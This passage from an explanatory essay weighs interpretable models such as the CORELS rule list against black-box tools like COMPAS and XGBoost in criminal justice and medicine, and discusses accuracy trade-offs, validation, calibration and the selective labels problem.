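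Rudin's best-known example is the rule list from the first section, which the CORELS algorithm learned from the Broward County data. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction.

1. A man aged 18 to 20: arrest within two years.
2. Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: arrest.
3. Anyone with more than three prior offences: arrest.
4. Everyone else: no arrest.

A man of 22 has two prior offences. Line 1 does not apply because he is over 20, but line 2 does, so the list predicts an arrest. If one of the offences belongs to someone else with the same name, he has only one, so lines 2 and 3 don't apply and the prediction changes to no arrest. He can work this out from his own record, which Glenn Rodriguez could not do with COMPAS. He can also see grounds for objecting to the list, since it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for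 a woman of the same age with three prior offences.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared such lists with COMPAS. They divided the records of 6,907 people into ten parts, fitted a list to nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The fitted lists differed from the one above mainly in their age bands. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Each figure varied by nearly two points from one part to the next, so the difference is too small to matter.

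Neither result is impressive. About 46% of these people faced a new charge within two years, so predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The comparison also reduces COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no, so it does not show how well COMPAS separates moderate from very high risk. Like COMPAS, the lists wrongly predicted arrest more often for black defendants, who in these data tended to be younger and had more past crimes (an average of 4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). Angelino and colleagues claim only that the fairness of a transparent model is easier to debate, not that their lists are fair.

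CORELS finds its lists by minimising

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005. With 6,217 people in the training data, a rule earns its place only if it prevents at least 31 mistakes. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm works out which groups of lists cannot beat the best one found so far and skips them. On the Broward County data, it takes less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data.

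### Why a simple model might be good enough

Rudin gives a general reason to expect simple models to do well.

1. A limited amount of data cannot single out one best model.
2. Many models, some of them very different from one another, therefore predict almost as well as the best.
3. If this group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that a simple one can closely imitate.
4. A simple model that predicts almost as well as the best one therefore probably exists.

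Rudin calls the group in step 2 the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The third step is a conjecture, which Rudin supports by pointing out that quite different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. This happens mainly with tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. There may also be many good networks for reading X-rays, but that does not mean any of them is simple.

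The argument also implies that if many equally accurate models exist, some may predict that the 22-year-old will not be arrested. This disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, is a possible ground for appeal. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But the 22-year-old would then have a true account of how the list classified him without knowing why the court used that list instead of another.

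Rudin gives practical reasons for simplicity too. A judge who can read a model knows what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, for example, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Short forms also contain fewer errors. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three items. (Equivant says that most COMPAS items do not affect the risk score, so fewer errors would matter.)

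People can also improve a model they understand. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

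Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for data in tables. Recent studies of health records give this claim mixed support. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) used five facts about each patient to predict recovery from surgery for bleeding around the brain. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.881, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.885. But the study had only 78 patients, and the researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. They warn against treating the result as proof that the methods are equally good, though they still prefer logistic regression for routine use.

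In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* (2025), a weighted sum that drops unhelpful inputs performed about as well as XGBoost. The researchers still chose XGBoost, partly because it handles missing values and SHAP can explain its outputs. The second reason is odd, since a weighted sum needs no separate explanation unless it has too many inputs to read.

Black boxes did better in two other studies. *AI-assisted screening for mild cognitive impairment using routine EHR data* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.84 to 0.85 for the best tree ensembles and lower values for logistic regression, but does not formally test the difference. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), XGBoost predicted falls in hospital more accurately than a readable points score, but the points score was substantially better than the tool already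 in use and fitted into nurses' existing routines. The comparison with the existing tool would matter more to a hospital that could not easily install XGBoost.

Wider surveys of tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. Additive models add up a curve for each input, like the one that revealed the asthma pattern. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call the results strong evidence against the trade-off. Their own study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but included no black boxes for comparison. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will be re-arrested, they found no stable ranking of the methods and no reliable way to tell in advance which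 would do best. An institution therefore can't show that it needs a black box by finding that one interpretable method is inaccurate.

The choice of method can greatly affect performance. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets, using scores from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to be interpretable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and scored 0.064 lower on the other.

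Even a small loss of accuracy can matter when a model assesses many people. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and treats the difference as a real loss. The paper defends combining a black box with explanations. It builds a predictor from the explanations and finds it almost as accurate as the black box. But a predictor can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons, as Rudin's example of race and criminal history shows. The paper also describes how easily an explanation can go wrong. During development, reading the wrong part of LIME's output reversed every explanation, so the researchers added a check to prevent it.

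Medical images are a harder case for interpretable design. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) supports interpretable design but calls it a challenge to keep models accurate on images and genetic data. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images, then adds up the similarities. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers with stored examples. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers built them.

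These comparisons are part of the network's own calculation. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a radiologist who sees two matching patches of lung may not know which feature made them match. When Nicolson and colleagues tested a similar network, its explanations did not significantly improve sonographers' accuracy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues list ten unsolved technical challenges, one of which is making the inner parts of neural networks correspond to separate concepts.

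Simple models are not yet a realistic substitute for language models when the input is text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts much of Rudin's criticism but writes that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes that a language model extract facts from a document and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities specified in advance by experts. A network for deciding who qualifies for a benefit, for example, would contain employment, income, residence and past contributions. An applicant could then challenge a particular link. Like VERDICT, the system that matches patients to clinical trials, this design still depends on the language model reading the document correctly. Leonelli calls the translation from language to probabilities the most uncertain part and gives no test of accuracy.

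Since the accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies so much, Rudin suggests requiring developers who introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are. A stricter rule would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Either rule would help a state that is buying a risk score, because the vendor profits from secrecy and has little reason to look for a free alternative. But the study of 78 surgical patients shows how easily two models can look equal in a small comparison. A regulator would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and require enough cases to detect it.

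### When a readable model misleads

People can misunderstand an interpretable model even when they can follow its calculation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends logistic regression and simple rules as the first choice for high-stakes clinical decisions, but warns that they mislead when their assumptions are wrong. Suppose very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous. A model that can only fit a straight line may give blood pressure a weight close to zero, and a doctor who reads that weight correctly may still conclude that blood pressure doesn't matter.

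More flexible models avoid this mistake but are harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contour plots of popular additive models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows only a simple hill shape for each pair of inputs. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that also include pairs of inputs. By this stricter standard, some models in the surveys above might not count as interpretable.

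A clear model can also describe an association without showing what causes it. In the pneumonia data, asthma predicted survival because of the treatment asthmatic patients received. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) uses additive models to examine the thresholds at which doctors start treatment. If doctors give an effective drug whenever a blood test exceeds 4.0, deaths may drop just above that threshold. A researcher can use the drop to ask whether treatment should start at a lower level, but a careless reader may think that 4.1 is a healthier result than 3.9.

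The same caution applies to the rule list. Angelino and colleagues say that their models cannot guide policy because they are not causal and do not account for how much harm different mistakes do. A prior offence may predict a new charge because it reflects a person's behaviour, because police watch people with records more closely, or both. The 22-year-old can see from the list that his two offences led to the prediction, but not what would reduce his chance of being arrested again.

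### The case for testing instead

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares black-box models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Patients took these drugs because they helped, and London argues that medicine should judge models the same way. Preferring a simpler model puts patients at risk if it is less accurate and offers no benefit to make up for it, and London calls a blanket preference of this kind a "lethal prejudice".

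Suppose a black box misses 5 in every 100 tumours and an interpretable model misses 8. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, the interpretable model would miss 300 more. A hospital would need a strong reason to accept those extra misses. But this argument for the black box applies only where the interpretable model is less accurate, so it gives courts no reason to prefer COMPAS to the rule list.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that patients benefit from a model only through what doctors do with it. Suppose doctors detect 85% of tumours alone, 95% with a black-box model and 92% with an interpretable one. If distrust leads them to use the black box for only half of their patients, they will detect 90% of tumours overall. If they use the interpretable model for nine patients in ten, they will detect 91.3%, even though that model is less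 accurate.

This could happen, but only if doctors use interpretable models more, or use them better. The sonographers did not rely significantly more on their network after seeing its explanations, so it isn't safe to assume that doctors will. The best way to find out would be a trial that gives each model to different doctors and counts the tumours they find. Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy in the laboratory is not enough, but their objection is also a reason for more testing.

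The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A tablet's ingredients and the biology it acts on are much the same in every hospital, while a model may rely on a particular scanner or local record-keeping habits. A model that worked at one hospital may fail at the next, as the COVID-19 networks did. New drugs also normally have to succeed in clinical trials. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues note that most medical AI devices had reached the US market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. So London's comparison supports black boxes that have passed clinical trials better than it supports many of those on sale.

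Babic and colleagues want regulators to require trials for at least some higher-risk devices and to pay less attention to whether a device is explainable. They argue that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false sense of knowing how the model works, and may confuse an investigation into what went wrong. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, likewise call rigorous validation a more direct way to achieve the goals that people often associate with explanations. They advise against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

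The European Society for Organ Transplantation similarly argues in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) that explanations are no substitute for validation and evidence of clinical benefit. It accepts that SHAP has shown promise in models of transplant outcomes, but warns that explaining wrong advice can make clinicians overconfident and their decisions worse. The society's working group reached this position through repeated discussion, without a formal vote, and members surveyed broadly agreed.

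Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to choose who gets one, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it is less accurate, so that everyone knows the rules in advance. This exception would not cover a tool that helps to read a biopsy. Bail and parole seem closer to the dialysis case, since the state imposes a serious burden on some people to protect others. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, goes further, arguing that interpretability by design is the most promising response to black boxes in medicine generally, ahead of explaining them or relying on their proven performance.

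### What validation involves

Developers usually begin by testing a model on cases held back from the training data. This internal validation can miss shortcuts, so they also need an external test on patients from other hospitals, and preferably on patients who arrive after the model is finished. In the study of coronary heart disease, a combination of several models had an AUC of 0.952 on past patients and 0.888 on later ones, where XGBoost alone reached 0.871. The AUC therefore differed more between the two groups of patients than between the two models.

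AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Kourounis and colleagues also want developers to report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. If a model doubled every risk, so that 5% became 10% and 20% became 40%, its ranking and AUC would stay the same. But a hospital that treats everyone above 30% would then treat many patients unnecessarily.

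Results for subgroups can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 900 patients from one ethnic group and 45% of 100 patients from another. Its overall accuracy is 90%, although it is wrong more often than right for the smaller group. Kourounis and colleagues ask developers to look for such gaps, report where predictions are less reliable, and explain how they dealt with missing data. They favour studies across several centres because transplant practice and patients vary between them.

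None of these tests shows whether the model improves care. To find out, researchers can randomly assign patients, doctors or hospitals to groups with or without the model and compare patients' outcomes. A trial includes the effects of doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice, which a test on stored records leaves out. But it takes time and money, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

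Testing has to continue once the model is in use, because new equipment, treatments and patients can make it less accurate. Kourounis and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance, for each tool, when staff should review, recalibrate or suspend it. European regulators currently authorise medical AI as fixed versions, and rules for models that keep learning after release remain unsettled.

### One patient or one defendant

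High average accuracy does not show whether a model is right about a particular patient or defendant. Researchers can measure accuracy among people similar to that person, but the groups shrink quickly as they match more traits. Dividing 1,000 test cases by sex, four age bands and five ethnic groups leaves an average of 25 people in each group. If the model is right about roughly 90% of a group that size, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

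Defenders of testing can reply that medicine has long worked this way. A trial shows that a drug helps patients on average, and a patient can reasonably take it without knowing whether it will help them. But patients can usually refuse a drug or stop taking it, while defendants cannot refuse a risk score or try another one, so defendants have a stronger claim to reasons that apply to their own case.

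An interpretable model gives the 22-year-old defendant only part of what he needs. The rule list is wrong for about a third of people, and he can't tell from reading it whether he is one of them. But he can check that the court applied it correctly, see which facts to verify, and point out what it leaves out, such as a recent injury. A court could offer some of this with a black box by letting him change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, as Babic and colleagues recommend for patients and doctors. He would have to guess which changes to try, though, whereas he can see every case at once in the rule list.

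Good test results can also hide a dangerous pattern, as they probably would have for the pneumonia networks. A trial might have exposed the problem with asthma, but only by sending asthmatic patients home, whereas a readable model revealed it without that risk.

### People the courts do not release

Validation is harder in criminal justice because courts never learn whether the people they detain would have reoffended. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. Suppose a tool gives each of 200 defendants a 40% risk of re-arrest. At their hearings, the judge learns that half of them have a stable home, which the tool does not record, and releases only those 100. The data then include outcomes only for defendants with a stable home.

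| | Released | Detained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Number re-arrested if all were free | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Rate | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Does the court see the outcome? | Yes | No | Only for those released |

The tool is correct, since 80 of the 200 would be re-arrested if all were free. But a researcher with data only on released people finds a re-arrest rate of 20% and concludes that the tool doubles the true risk. A faulty tool that gave everyone a 20% risk would match that researcher's data exactly. If the court relied on the faulty tool and released all 200 people, it would expect 40 re-arrests and get 80.

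In this example, 20 of the 100 released people were re-arrested. If the other 100 had been released, none or all of them might have been re-arrested. The rate for the whole group could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Data on police searches have the same gap. Angelino and colleagues also built rule lists to predict whether officers in New York would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. Of 376,488 stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, they could use only the 325,800 in which officers frisked or searched the person. Nobody knows how many of the other 50,688 people were armed. A rule list trained on such data lacks their outcomes, just as a black box would, and reading the list would not reveal that they are missing. The comparison between rule lists and COMPAS could have a similar weakness if judges kept some of the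 riskier defendants in jail.

Differences between judges can provide some of the missing outcome data. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and researchers can track what happens after their release. This method provides no outcome data for defendants whom every judge would detain.

A randomised trial can test a tool without guessing what detained people would have done if released. Suppose courts using the tool detain 300 of 1,000 defendants, similar courts without it detain 400 of 1,000, and police re-arrest 80 people in each group. The tool has kept 100 people out of jail without a rise in recorded re-arrests. This comparison of two policies can support a decision to adopt the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool was wrong about any particular defendant among the 300 detained.
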